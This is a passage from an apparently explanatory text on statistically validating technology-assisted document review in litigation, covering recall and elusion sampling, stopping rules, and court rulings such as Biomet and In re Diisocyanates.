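Instead of separate samples, a party can draw a **simple random sample** of the whole collection at the end of the review. Estimated recall is the share of the sample's responsive documents that the review found. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend this for most cases, including reviews that combine several methods. In their example, a million documents have gone through human review, active learning or an LLM, and 25 percent are responsive. A sample of 1,600 contains 400 responsive documents, of which the review found 350, so estimated recall is 87.5 percent, plus or minus 3.3 points.

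A simple random sample is easier to explain to a judge, and every sampled document counts equally. It can also be nearly as precise. In the first worked example, a simple random sample of 3,000 would give a margin of error of 4.1 points, against 4.0 for the three separate samples. The main benefit of separate samples is that they give more information about individual groups. A simple random sample would include only about 150 documents that reviewers had rejected, compared with Gilbert's 500, so it would provide weaker evidence about whether reviewers were responsible for the misses.

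It would also include about 300 documents marked responsive instead of 500, so it would measure precision less exactly. Precision can matter to the requesting party too. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2018 airline antitrust case in which one defendant produced 3.5 million documents, of which only about 600,000 were responsive. The production had 97 percent recall and 17 percent precision.

The **control set** used in early TAR is also a simple random sample, and recall is calculated from it in the same way, but the estimate is ready while there is still time to improve the software. When prevalence is low, however, reviewers must read a large control set to get a precise estimate. In the ACEDS article, a collection with 3 percent prevalence needs a control set of about 5,000 documents for a 5-point margin of error. The control set Grossman and Cormack described, with 70 responsive documents,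 gives a margin of about 9 points if recall is 80 percent.

A control set can also become misleading when it is used repeatedly. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that many parties recalculate recall after every batch and stop the first time it reaches the target. This tends to end the review when the sample happens to overestimate recall, so true recall at that point is lower on average than the estimate. A party that has used a sample this way needs a new one for its final recall estimate.

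Some parties instead estimate prevalence at the start, sample only the discarded documents at the end, and **subtract the estimated misses from the estimated total** to get the number of responsive documents the review found. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them responsive according to an early sample. The review marks 8,500 as responsive. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains ten responsive ones, which suggests about 3,290 misses, with a range of 1,720 to 5,900. They calculate recall of 67 percent, with an interval of 41 to 83 percent.

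Part of that width, which they describe as an unavoidable consequence of low prevalence, comes from the subtraction. If the total is fixed at 10,000, every additional miss also counts as one fewer document found. Suppose the party had also sampled the 8,500 documents marked responsive and confirmed that about 6,700 were. The same range of misses would then give recall between roughly 53 and 80 percent. The interval of 41 to 83 percent is also calculated as if the 10,000 were exact, although that figure came from a sample and has its own margin of error. Coding a few hundred of the documents marked responsive is therefore worth the effort.

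### Whether an estimate can show that a review succeeded

In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack write that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate, which "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success." They compare such an estimate to a patient's temperature. A falling temperature suggests that an antibiotic is working, but it does not prove that the infection is gone, and doctors choose the drug because of trials on other patients. In their view, researchers devised recall to compare search methods under controlled conditions, not to be the sole test of when a particular review may end. A judge also can't determine from a recall estimate whether further review would find enough to justify the expense, which proportionality requires the judge to consider.

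The second version of the worked example, with an estimate of 80 percent, supports their point about failure and success. If true recall is 50 percent, the review has found 9,000 responsive documents and missed another 9,000, and the unread sample would contain about 18 responsive documents on average. The chance of finding four or fewer, and so estimating recall at 80 percent or more, is about one in ten thousand. If true recall is 70 percent, that chance is about one in seven. The sample would almost certainly reveal recall as low as 50 percent, but a good result would not rule out recall of 70 percent.

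Ahmadia and colleagues reply, in effect, that the law requires a reasonable search, not a guarantee. They argue that a party meets this standard by measuring what the review achieved and reporting the result honestly, whichever technology it used. They would also give the opposing party the confidence interval along with the estimate. Their position is closer in practice to Grossman and Cormack's than this suggests, since Grossman and Cormack also want a blind sample at the end of every review. Grossman and Cormack would add evidence from earlier tests that the method works, and they say that neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

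How much an estimate can prove depends on the case. In the first worked example, with 11 percent prevalence, the producing party can say with good reason that recall is at least 76 percent by its own lawyer's reading of the requests. That is positive evidence of a reasonable search, and Grossman and Cormack understate its value in their warning. At 1 percent prevalence, the same work does not rule out that the review missed a third of the responsive documents, so the party has to rely more on evidence about its method.

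Grossman and Cormack also suggest a stronger test, which they said in 2020 no one had yet used. Two equally qualified teams would code the validation sample independently. One team's decisions would serve as the answer key for scoring both the review and the second team. If the review did at least as well as the second team, the party could reasonably conclude that it had matched what careful people would have achieved by reading everything. This would account for the disagreement between reviewers that makes a single recall figure hard to interpret. It would also double the cost of coding the sample, and with only a few responsive documents in the sample, the comparison would be as imprecise as the recall estimate.

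Webber accepts that when a collection has low prevalence, the interval may be so wide that it seems useless, but he argues that this makes reporting it more important. An opponent who hears only that recall was 80 percent may let the matter rest. If the report shows that recall could be anywhere from 65 to 91 percent, the opponent can ask for a larger sample before agreeing that the review is finished.

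## Testing the discarded documents by elusion sampling

Many producing parties test only the documents they have set aside, known as the null set. They have a person code a random sample of these documents and report elusion, the share of the sample that is responsive. If 24 of 2,400 sampled documents are responsive, elusion is 1 percent.

The meaning of that figure depends on what the party put in the pile. In the 2023 *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro, the special master in a patent case, included in the pile both the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers had read and rejected. In continuous active learning, the sample often comes only from documents that nobody has read, so it can't reveal a reviewer's mistake.

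### Why lawyers like the test

An elusion sample is drawn from the discarded documents, where most of the misses should be, and a judge can understand the result without a background in statistics. Every sampled document also counts toward the estimate, which is not the case when estimating recall. ACEDS adds that a party can train its software on nearly everything it has reviewed, because it doesn't have to hold back a control set.

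The test works with any review method. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), the parties had agreed on a keyword search, but Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston still required an elusion sample. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* notes that lawyers more commonly used the test with predictive coding. According to Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, the producing party had to hand over any responsive documents in the sample, and the other side could use them to seek more discovery. Five years later, Favro called elusion testing standard practice.

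The customary elusion sample is about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the field. That size does not depend on how many responsive documents the review found.

### What a low rate can hide

Suppose a review of a million documents finds 30,000 responsive ones and discards 970,000, and assume for now that the reviewers coded everything they read correctly. At 3 percent elusion, the review missed 29,100 documents, almost as many as it found, so recall is about 51 percent. At 1 percent elusion, it missed 9,700, and recall is about 76 percent.

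If the review had found only 10,000 responsive documents, 3 percent elusion would mean 29,700 misses and recall of about 25 percent.

| Found | Discarded | Recall at 3% elusion | Recall at 1% elusion | Highest elusion that allows 75% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 900,000 | 79% | 92% | 3.7% |
| 30,000 | 970,000 | 51% | 76% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 990,000 | 25% | 50% | 0.3% |

A fixed cap, like the 3 percent limit in *Cerebras*, is therefore strict in some collections and nearly meaningless in others. If 2 percent of a collection is responsive, a party could discard every document unread and pass, with elusion of 2 percent and recall of zero.

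A party can also lower its elusion rate by adding irrelevant documents to the null set. In the first example, adding 970,000 irrelevant newsletters would cut elusion from 3 to 1.5 percent but leave recall at 51 percent.

Favro's case shows that a low elusion rate can still leave many relevant documents in the null set. Deal Genius, the producing party, had exported the complete mailboxes of two custodians, about 655,000 emails, although the court had ordered it to review only about four years of email. It sampled 2,397 documents from the null set and found two responsive ones, an elusion rate of 0.08 percent. That is far below 2 percent, Favro's example of a benchmark parties might agree on. But the null set eventually reached 662,502 documents, and he calculated that about 530 of them were relevant. The redone production that the test was meant to check had contained 54 documents, though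 Deal Genius had also produced others.

The opponent, O2COOL, then asked for one more search, for documents containing "fan," a word beginning with "neck" and either of two people's names. It returned 28 documents, all relevant. Favro thought this cast doubt on the elusion test because the sample had included none of the 28, but a sample that size had only about an 11 percent chance of including any of them. The test had worked, since it implied hundreds of missed documents and the new search found some. Looking only at the percentage would have obscured how many were missed. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a second search as well.

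### Turning a recall target into an elusion limit

A party can avoid an arbitrary cap by starting from the recall it wants. If the review found F documents, discarded D and has a recall target of R, it can miss at most F × (1 − R) / R documents. Dividing by the size of the discard pile gives the limit:

Maximum elusion = F × (1 − R) / (R × D)

In an example from ACEDS, a review has found 4,000 responsive documents and discarded 100,000 others, and the target is 75 percent recall. The review can miss at most 1,333 responsive documents, so elusion must not exceed 1.33 percent.

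The party chooses the smallest sample in which the elusion rate it expects would give a 95 percent confidence interval entirely below the limit. With expected elusion of 0.65 percent, that takes 1,078 documents, and the review passes if no more than seven are responsive. In the example, the reviewers find three. Elusion is then probably between 0.06 and 0.81 percent, which puts recall between 83 and 99 percent.

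This method protects the requesting party better than it protects a producing party that has done good work. If true elusion is the expected 0.65 percent, recall is 86 percent, well above the target. But the sample will contain seven responsive documents on average, so about two times in five it will contain eight or more and the review will fail. A larger sample would make that less likely.

A party that expects no misses could use the same method to justify a sample of about 285 documents. The review would then fail if the sample contained even one responsive document. A review with 0.65 percent elusion would pass about one time in six.

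### What zero hits in 1,500 documents establishes

When a sample contains no responsive documents, a shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit on elusion at 95 percent confidence by dividing 3 by the sample size. For a sample of 1,500 documents, the limit is 0.2 percent.

If at most 0.2 percent of the discarded documents are relevant, a null set of 970,000 could contain about 1,940 missed documents. If the review found 30,000 relevant documents, recall is at least about 94 percent, an excellent result. If it found only 1,000 and discarded 999,000, it could have missed about 2,000, and recall could be as low as 33 percent.

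Both calculations also assume that the person coding the sample recognizes every responsive document. If that person misses three in ten, the upper limit rises from 0.2 to about 0.29 percent, or roughly 2,800 documents in the larger review.

### Recall or elusion in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*

In the 2024 *Tremblay* dispute, OpenAI and authors whose work it had used for training asked Judge Illman to decide whether recall or elusion was the right way to evaluate a search. The plaintiffs also wanted to sample about 3,400 documents, while OpenAI wanted about 385.

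The difference in sample size matters a great deal if the parties use elusion to work out recall. Suppose each side had sampled the null set of 970,000 in the earlier example, and about 1 percent of each sample was responsive. The smaller sample would contain four responsive documents, and recall could be anywhere from 54 to 92 percent. The larger would contain 34, and the range would be 69 to 82 percent. (Both ranges use 95 percent confidence.)

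Illman adopted neither side's sampling figures. He ordered each party to disclose its validation methods and end-to-end recall, and he let the requesting party ask reasonable questions about the validation, according to Sidley. He required the parties to discuss any disputes, including any over the settings used to calculate recall. He refused to give the requesting party a say in choosing the search terms because he feared delay.

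The plaintiffs could therefore expect a recall figure, not just an elusion rate. But the order didn't specify how to calculate recall, so a party could still derive it from an elusion sample. In a comment published with Exterro's *Reasonable and Proportionate Methodologies Sufficient to Meet Discovery Obligations*, retired judge Andrew Peck said that in such disputes a judge can sometimes do little more than decide the easy issues and tell the lawyers to keep talking.

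### Why elusion alone overstates recall

To calculate recall from an elusion sample, a party usually divides the number of documents its reviewers marked responsive by that number plus the estimated number of responsive documents left unread. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, objects in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* that this assumes the reviewers were right about every document they marked responsive and every document they rejected. Mistakes of either kind make recall look better than it is.

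In his example, reviewers mark 250,000 documents responsive and reject 750,000, and another four million go unread. An elusion sample finds that 2 percent of the unread documents, or 80,000, are responsive, so recall appears to be 76 percent (250,000 of 330,000). Samples of the documents that were read then show that only 225,000 of those marked responsive are responsive, and that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 others, so recall is actually 37 percent (225,000 of 605,000).

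Nearly all of the drop comes from the wrongly rejected documents. Correcting only the documents wrongly marked responsive would lower recall from 76 to 74 percent. Forrest's example assumes very poor reviewers, who were wrong about 40 percent of what they rejected. In the earlier example with *Broiler Chicken* sample sizes, where reviewers were wrong about 5 percent of what they rejected, an elusion sample alone would have put recall at 85 percent instead of 82. How much an elusion test overstates recall depends mostly on the quality of the human review, which the test doesn't measure.

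In one real example, the Redgrave comparison, the older active-learning tool reported 100 percent recall, while the blind sample showed 64 percent. The tool's figure was so high because its elusion sample contained no responsive documents and excluded the documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected. Cameron calls this "validation theatre" because a well-established test, used correctly, gave a near-perfect score to a review that missed more than a third of the responsive documents.

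The barristers' review in Ireland produced similar gaps. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* gives three estimates of the recall of the provider's tool for six groups of document requests. The first uses the original reviewers' coding of an elusion sample, the second uses an independent reviewer's coding of the same sample, and the third uses an independent reviewer's coding of a blind sample that included documents the barristers had already reviewed.

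| Request group | Elusion sample, original reviewers | Same sample, independent reviewer | Blind sample including reviewed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The original reviewers' elusion tests gave higher recall estimates than the blind review for five of the six groups, by 16 to 36 points. The paper calls for lawyers to stop using the test immediately, partly because reviewers who know that the sample is supposed to be irrelevant are biased. That is plausible, but the table gives it only mixed support. The independent reviewer's coding led to a higher estimate than the original reviewers' for three groups and a lower one for two. The two sets of elusion estimates average 70 and 69 percent, while the blind estimates average 52, so using an independent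 reviewer was not enough to close the gap.

The table also shows how unstable elusion is when it depends so heavily on a few coding decisions. For group 9, recall fell from 91 to 40 percent when a different person coded the sample. The paper reports no margins of error, the review of group 3 ended early, and two of the five authors had developed the competing tool. Still, the error is in the same direction as in the Redgrave result, which came from a firm whose findings favored a different product.

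### Using elusion as a screening test

These objections are much weaker when a party uses elusion to detect failure. Suppose that, in the review that found 30,000 documents and discarded 970,000, the party samples 383 of the discarded documents and finds that 20 are responsive. Recall is then probably no better than about 50 percent, and any mistakes in the reviewers' earlier coding would lower it further. Reading the sample would take perhaps ten to thirteen hours at the Redgrave team's pace, and the party would then know that it has more work to do, unless the person coding the sample marked many irrelevant documents as responsive. A low elusion rate justifies moving on to a fuller test.

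A party can also use elusion as an acceptance test, with a limit calculated from a recall target, if it has separate evidence that its reviewers were accurate. Without that evidence, the result applies only to the documents the software excluded. Judge Singh rejected Express Scripts' elusion-based plan in the insulin litigation, although Forrest quotes her as "reluctant to force a responding party to adopt validation metrics" chosen by its opponent. The court in the Uber passenger litigation also rejected an elusion-only proposal and required samples from all three groups.

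The fuller test, which samples the whole collection, may take little more effort. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, part of the manual for its review software, recommends this option, called "Elusion with Recall," over "Elusion Only." According to the manual, the two take roughly the same effort near the end of a review that began with the documents most likely to be relevant, because reviewers have already coded most of the high-ranking documents in the sample. But this saves effort only if the party reuses the original decisions. To check whether those decisions were right, the party has to pay someone to code the documents again without seeing how they were first coded.

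## Deciding when to stop reviewing

In continuous active learning, the software shows reviewers the documents most likely to be responsive first, so later batches usually contain fewer responsive ones. Reviewers read two documents to find a responsive one when half of the batch is responsive, but fifty when only 2 percent is, which takes 75 to 100 minutes at the Redgrave team's pace. Eventually, finding another responsive document costs more than it is worth, and the producing party has to decide when that point has come without knowing how many responsive documents remain.

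### Falling yield and the knee

The simplest stopping rules depend on how many relevant documents reviewers are still finding. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Eugene Yang, David Lewis and Ophir Frieder) describes an industry convention of stopping when no more than 10 percent of a batch is responsive. Other teams stop after a long run of irrelevant documents. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool with that option, used to choose studies for scientific reviews. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies have found that stopping after such a run often gives low recall or saves little work.

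Yield measures the cost of finding the next relevant document, which bears directly on proportionality, but it does not measure recall. A low-yield batch may also come early, before the software has learned much.

Cormack and Grossman's knee method uses the whole history of the review. A plot of responsive documents found against documents read climbs steeply and then flattens. The knee is the bend in that curve, and the method compares the share of documents that were responsive before it with the share after it. Suppose reviewers found 2,000 responsive documents in the first 4,000 they read and 400 in the next 6,000. The share has fallen from 50 percent to just under 7 percent, a ratio of about 7.5. The method stops a review when this ratio reaches 6, provided reviewers have found at least 150 responsive documents. If they have found fewer, the ratio must be much higher. The method never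 stops a review before reviewers have read about 1,000 documents. Cormack and Grossman designed it for a recall target of 70 percent.

### Estimating how many remain

Another group of rules estimates the number of responsive documents still unread. Yang, Lewis and Frieder's Quant method uses the probability of responsiveness that the software assigns to each document. If the probabilities add up to 7,500 for the documents read and 2,500 for the rest, estimated recall is 75 percent. The method uses predictions even for documents that reviewers have coded, because errors in the same direction then partly cancel out in the ratio. A more cautious version, QuantCI, stops the review only when the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval for recall reaches the target.

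A stopping rule by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, which the TiAb tool also offers, uses a statistical test. One version treats the most recently read documents as a random sample of what was left, although they were the ones ranked most likely to be relevant. It therefore overestimates how many relevant documents remain unread and tends to stop the review late.

Yang and colleagues compared these rules in 450 simulated reviews of news articles. The table shows the typical error in recall, in percentage points above or below the target, calculated as the square root of their mean squared error. Cost is a multiple of the cost of a perfectly timed stop and includes a penalty for stopping too early.

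| Rule | Error, 70% target | Cost, 70% target | Error, 90% target | Cost, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first batch with 10% yield or less | 50 | 13.7 | 63 | 10.3 |
| Same, but wait three more batches | 35 | 5.2 | 42 | 3.6 |
| Knee | 18 | 2.4 | 17 | 2.4 |
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, without random sampling | 25 | 12.3 | 9 | 17.3 |
| Quant | 27 | 2.9 | 22 | 2.8 |
| QuantCI | 21 | 2.4 | 14 | 3.4 |

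The knee and QuantCI did well on cost, but a lawyer could not certify 70 percent recall using a rule that typically misses by around 20 points. Quant also has a weakness that matters in litigation, because it relies on the model that ranked the documents. If that model wrongly scores a group of documents as irrelevant, they rank low and add almost nothing to Quant's estimate of how many relevant documents remain. Quant tended to stop too early on topics that were hard for the software and too late on easy ones.

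Bron and colleagues borrow a method that ecologists use to count wildlife. An ecologist who catches and marks some fish, releases them and then catches mostly unmarked ones can infer that the lake holds many more. In document review, several models searching the same collection can take the place of repeated catches. To estimate how many items were never caught, their formula, Chao's estimator, squares the number caught exactly once and divides by twice the number caught exactly twice. If 120 responsive documents were each found by only one model and another 240 by exactly two, the estimate is that 30 remain unfound. Bron and colleagues report that a stopping rule based on this estimator performed well in simulations on several datasets. But models trained on the same decisions may all overlook the same documents, which would make the estimate too low.

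### Certifying recall with a hidden sample

Lewis and colleagues developed a stopping rule that needs no assumptions about the software. Before the review starts, a lawyer codes randomly drawn documents until the sample contains a chosen number of responsive ones. The review team and the software don't learn which these are. As the review runs as usual, the party counts how many of these responsive documents the review has reached.

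Suppose there are 14 hidden responsive documents, and the review has reached all of them. If it had reached less than 80 percent of all responsive documents, each hidden one would have had less than an 80 percent chance of being reached. The chance of reaching all 14 would be below 0.8 to the 14th power, or about 4.4 percent. The party can therefore claim recall of at least 80 percent with 95 percent confidence. Thirteen would not be enough, because 0.8 to the 13th power is about 5.5 percent.

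With a larger sample, the review can miss a few. For a sample of r responsive documents and a recall target t, the party needs the smallest number j for which

P(at least j of r reached, if recall is t) ≤ 5%

This is an ordinary binomial calculation. The table gives the results for a target of 80 percent. The last column is the average recall when the rule stops the review, calculated from a formula in the paper.

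| Hidden responsive documents | Number the review must reach | Random documents to code at 1% prevalence | Average recall at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 1,400 | 93% |
| 22 | 21 | 2,200 | 91% |
| 30 | 28 | 3,000 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 5,000 | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | 15,800 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 45,700 | 83% |

A party can check its count after every batch without invalidating the guarantee. This works because recall reaches 80 percent at the 80th percentile of the responsive documents, numbered in the order the review reaches them, and statisticians have long known how to use a random sample to put a confidence bound on a percentile. The bound depends only on how many sample documents the review must reach, which the party fixes in advance.

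Reviewers commonly stop as soon as recall in the sample reaches 80 percent. With a sample of 30 hidden relevant documents, they would stop on finding the 24th. True recall would then average about 77 percent, and it would be below 80 percent about six times in ten. Waiting for the 28th cuts that risk to under 5 percent.

The guarantee covers every document reviewers see, including any they wrongly reject. A stricter party could count a hidden document only when reviewers mark it responsive. The same arithmetic would apply, but careless reviewers might never reach the required number.

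### The cost of overshooting

Finding the 14-document sample means coding 1,400 documents, which takes a lawyer only 35 to 47 hours. But the review can't stop until it reaches the last of the 14, however far down the ranking that is. About half the time, recall will have passed 95 percent by then. The last responsive documents tend to be far apart in the ranking, so each extra point of recall requires reviewing more documents than the one before.

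Lewis and colleagues measured the effect on nine topics in a collection of about 161,000 news articles, drawing 100 different hidden samples of each size. On one topic, the largest review with 14 hidden documents covered 14 times as many documents as the largest with 30. On another, the largest review with 14 covered 152,324 documents, including the sample, or nearly the whole collection. They concluded that for most topics a party saves money by coding a larger sample.

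The exception was a topic with a prevalence of 0.24 percent that was easy for the software. Finding each hidden document meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones, while the review had found every responsive one after at most 6,400 documents. Reviewing longer than necessary could never add much work, so the smallest sample was best.

The right sample size also goes up in steps. A sample of 21 is worse than one of 14 on most topics because the review must still reach every sampled document, and there are more of them. With a sample of 22, the review can miss one. Allowing a miss also protects against coding errors. If the lawyer mistakenly marks an irrelevant document responsive and the software correctly ranks it near the bottom, a rule that requires reaching all 14 would force reviewers to read almost everything.

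Earlier research often treated recall above the target as a bonus. Lewis and colleagues point out that a litigant who has to hand over 80 percent of the responsive documents does not want its vendor to deliver 90. The requesting party would prefer the higher figure, and the litigant is bound to 80 percent only if the parties have agreed to it or the court has ordered it.

### Testing until the review passes

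Many teams instead review until the yield of responsive documents drops, then sample the unread documents. If the sample contains too many responsive documents, the team adds it to the training data, reviews some more and draws another sample, repeating this until a sample passes. Some teams require a sample with no responsive documents.

Even if each test is sound, repeating tests until one passes raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose recall is stuck just below the target, and each test has a 5 percent chance of passing the review anyway. The chance that at least one of ten independent tests passes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. In practice, recall usually rises between tests, so some later passes are correct, but the party can no longer claim 95 percent confidence in the result. The problem gets worse if nothing limits the number of attempts. *Hypothesis testing with e-values*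 (2024) explains that, in most typical situations, a researcher who keeps adding data and rechecking an ordinary test is certain to get a false positive eventually.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a party that fails a test and changes its search to use either a fresh sample or a method for repeated testing that it specified beforehand. The ten tests above all used fresh samples, yet their combined risk still exceeded 5 percent, so a party that expects to test more than once also has to divide the 5 percent risk among the tests.

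Planning for ten tests less than doubles the sample needed for each one. With a 5 percent risk of error, a single test needs a sample of 299 documents, none of them responsive, to show that at most 1 percent of the unread documents are responsive. If the party plans for ten tests and allows each a 0.5 percent risk, each needs 528. Statisticians have also developed tests that stay valid however often someone looks at the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that these are less powerful in practice than a test designed for one fixed sample size, so a party would generally need to sample more documents to reach the same conclusion.

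Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also describe a way to avoid dividing the risk when the ranking is fixed, as in early TAR. Before testing, the party chooses several cutoffs, say 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 documents, and a limit on how many responsive documents it may miss. It tests the largest cutoff first, then the next smaller one, until a cutoff fails, and uses the last one that passed. The party can end up with an inadequate cutoff only if the first inadequate one it tests passes by luck, so the total risk stays at 5 percent. The hidden sample is better suited to a continuous review, which works from the top of the ranking down.

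### Rules that weigh what a document is worth

Most research on stopping still aims at a recall target. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) describes GRLStop, a stopping rule learned by trial and error that can serve several targets with one model. It performed well compared with several other rules on six collections, including one from the TREC Legal Track.

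*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) drops the recall target. Its rule estimates the chance that the next document supplies useful evidence and multiplies it by the value of settling the question the search is meant to answer. The search stops if the result is less than the cost of reading the document. A patent examiner deciding whether to reject an application, for instance, can settle the question with just one earlier description of the invention.

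Fletcher and Stevenson tested the rule on 1,000 simulated patent decisions, half of which should have ended in rejection. When both kinds of error counted equally, one version required reading 3.3 documents on average and reached the right decision 92 percent of the time. Lewis and colleagues' hidden-sample rule was right every time but required reading 2,148. Fletcher and Stevenson score that as a heavy loss because, in their scoring, reading 250 documents cancels the gain from a correct decision. The gap would narrow if reading counted for less or mistakes counted for more.

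A companion study, *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026), evaluates a stopping rule for reviews of whether a medical test detects more than 75 percent of the people who have a condition. The rule stops the review when the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate lies entirely above or below 75 percent. Over 135 such questions, it found 42 percent of the relevant studies on average, left 74 percent of the documents unread and reached the same conclusion as the full evidence 93 percent of the time. A version of the knee method left 75 percent unread and reached the same conclusion 98 percent of the time, so the new rule had no advantage on those measures, but it was better at identifying when there was too little evidence to justify stopping.

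These rules suit a searcher who will also make the decision. In litigation, the producing party searches for the documents and its opponent uses them, often against the producing party. A company that finds one damaging email cannot stop searching on the ground that the email settles the point. Importance does count under Rule 26, though, and the parties in an antitrust case argued over how it should affect the stopping point.

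### The diisocyanates recommendation

The plaintiffs in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* accused BASF, Dow and other companies of conspiring to raise the prices of chemicals used in polyurethane foam. The defendants had collected more than 10 million documents and planned to use continuous active learning. The two sides could not agree on when the review should end, so the court asked its special master, the retired judge James Francis, for a recommendation.

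The defendants in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* wanted to estimate the number of responsive documents from a random sample at the start and pause when they had found 70 percent of that number. Francis (2021) explains the plan with an example in which a sample of 2,400 documents contains 72 responsive ones, or 3 percent. A collection of 100,000 should then contain about 3,000 responsive documents, and the review would pause at 2,100. But with a sample that size, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,390 to 3,760, so recall at the pause could be between 56 and 88 percent. Lewis and colleagues call this the countdown method and consider it seriously flawed. If the first estimate is too high, the review may reach the end of the collection without reaching its target.

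The defendants would then have run an elusion test and, if estimated recall was below 70 percent, kept reviewing until it reached that level. The objection to other repeated tests applies here too.

The plaintiffs, with Grossman as their expert, proposed letting the defendants stop reviewing only when no more than 5 to 10 percent of the documents in the last two batches were responsive and none of the responsive ones was new or more than marginally relevant. The defendants would also have to identify which produced documents came from those batches, so that the plaintiffs could object.

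In August 2021 Francis recommended that the judge reject both plans. He found it unreasonable for the defendants to use continuous active learning and ignore what was in its last batches. If those batches contain only routine invoices, there is little reason to continue, but if they contain important evidence, the review should go on. The opponent can check this from documents it is entitled to anyway, without seeing irrelevant ones. But he thought it would be "arbitrary to impose rigid stopping criteria," since a batch could be more than 10 percent responsive and still consist entirely of routine invoices.

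Francis's approach fits the proportionality rule better than a recall target alone because it is based on what further reading would add. But the last batches contain only the documents the software ranks next, so the review can look complete while a whole category, like the spreadsheets in Cormack and Grossman's example, remains unread. A random sample can reveal such a gap, so a party needs both kinds of evidence. Francis did not propose giving up recall estimates, and he faulted the defendants because their estimates left out the documents excluded by search terms.

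Francis was less demanding about reviewers' mistakes. The plaintiffs wanted the recall estimate to count responsive documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected. He replied that courts had generally not required this and that the parties could allow for such mistakes by raising the recall target, for example from 70 percent to 72 or 75. In the Redgrave comparison, reviewers' mistakes lowered recall from 97 to 64 percent, far more than such an adjustment would cover.

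## How a review can pass validation and still miss what matters

The *Diisocyanates* defendants proposed to leave documents culled before the software ranking out of their recall estimate. Such an estimate can be accurate for the files tested even if the culling removed much of what the other side requested.

### Documents lost before the counting starts

The best-known ruling on such losses is *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation*, issued in 2013 by the federal district court in northern Indiana. Hundreds of plaintiffs were suing Biomet over its hip implants. The company had begun searching its files before the federal courts combined the lawsuits. It used search terms to cut 19.5 million documents and attachments to 3.9 million, then removed duplicates, which left 2.9 million. Biomet then used TAR to decide which of those to produce.

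According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, Biomet had handed over 2.5 million documents by April 2013, though the Sedona Conference says TAR selected almost two million. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought the total should be closer to 10 million. They wanted Biomet to start again and run TAR on everything it had collected.

Judge Robert Miller refused. He wrote that the question was whether Biomet's procedure met its obligations, not whether TAR would have worked better than keywords. He concluded that the new search would find only "a comparatively modest number of documents" (Backstop LLP, 2013). Testing that conclusion would cost Biomet "a million, or millions, of dollars," and he thought the likely benefit too small to justify that, even with so many plaintiffs and so much money at stake. He would have allowed the new search if the plaintiffs had paid the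 extra cost (Arnold & Porter, 2013).

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) objected that the judge had accepted measurements of precision when he needed recall. Biomet's search terms excluded 15.6 million documents. If 1 percent of those were responsive, the terms missed 156,000 responsive documents. That would be 9 percent of all responsive documents if the terms kept 1.5 million of them, but 34 percent if they kept 300,000.

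Courts have disagreed about culling documents before TAR, but the Sedona Conference sees a growing trend toward allowing it. Judge Beeler followed *Biomet* on this point in *Schulte*. In *Rio Tinto*, the court accepted a cull because the parties had agreed to it, but remarked that it "should not occur in a perfect world."

Proportionality is a good reason not to make a company redo a review of 19.5 million documents, but a much weaker reason to ignore the responsive documents lost to search terms when reporting recall, because sampling the excluded files takes far less work than reviewing them all. At the Redgrave team's pace, coding a sample of 2,400 would take 60 to 80 hours. If 24 were responsive, a party in Biomet's position could estimate that its search terms had excluded between 100,000 and 230,000 responsive documents.

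Later stages lose more. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack give an example in which search terms have 70 percent recall, the TAR tool 80 percent and the human reviewers 75 percent. For a collection with 10,000 responsive documents, the losses work out like this:

| Stage | Responsive documents going in | Recall of the stage | Responsive documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms | 10,000 | 70% | 7,000 |
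| TAR tool | 7,000 | 80% | 5,600 |
| Human review | 5,600 | 75% | 4,200 |

The party produces 42 percent of the responsive documents. It will report 80 percent if it validates only the software, and 60 percent if it validates the software and the reviewers together but ignores the cull.

Multiplying the rates gives an exact result only when each rate is measured on the documents that reach that stage. If the party tested each method separately on the whole collection, multiplying the rates may overstate the loss, because both methods can miss the same documents. For example, an email full of code names might contain none of the search terms and also rank low in the software. If the search terms had already removed every responsive document the software would miss, the two stages together would find 70 percent of the responsive documents, not 56.

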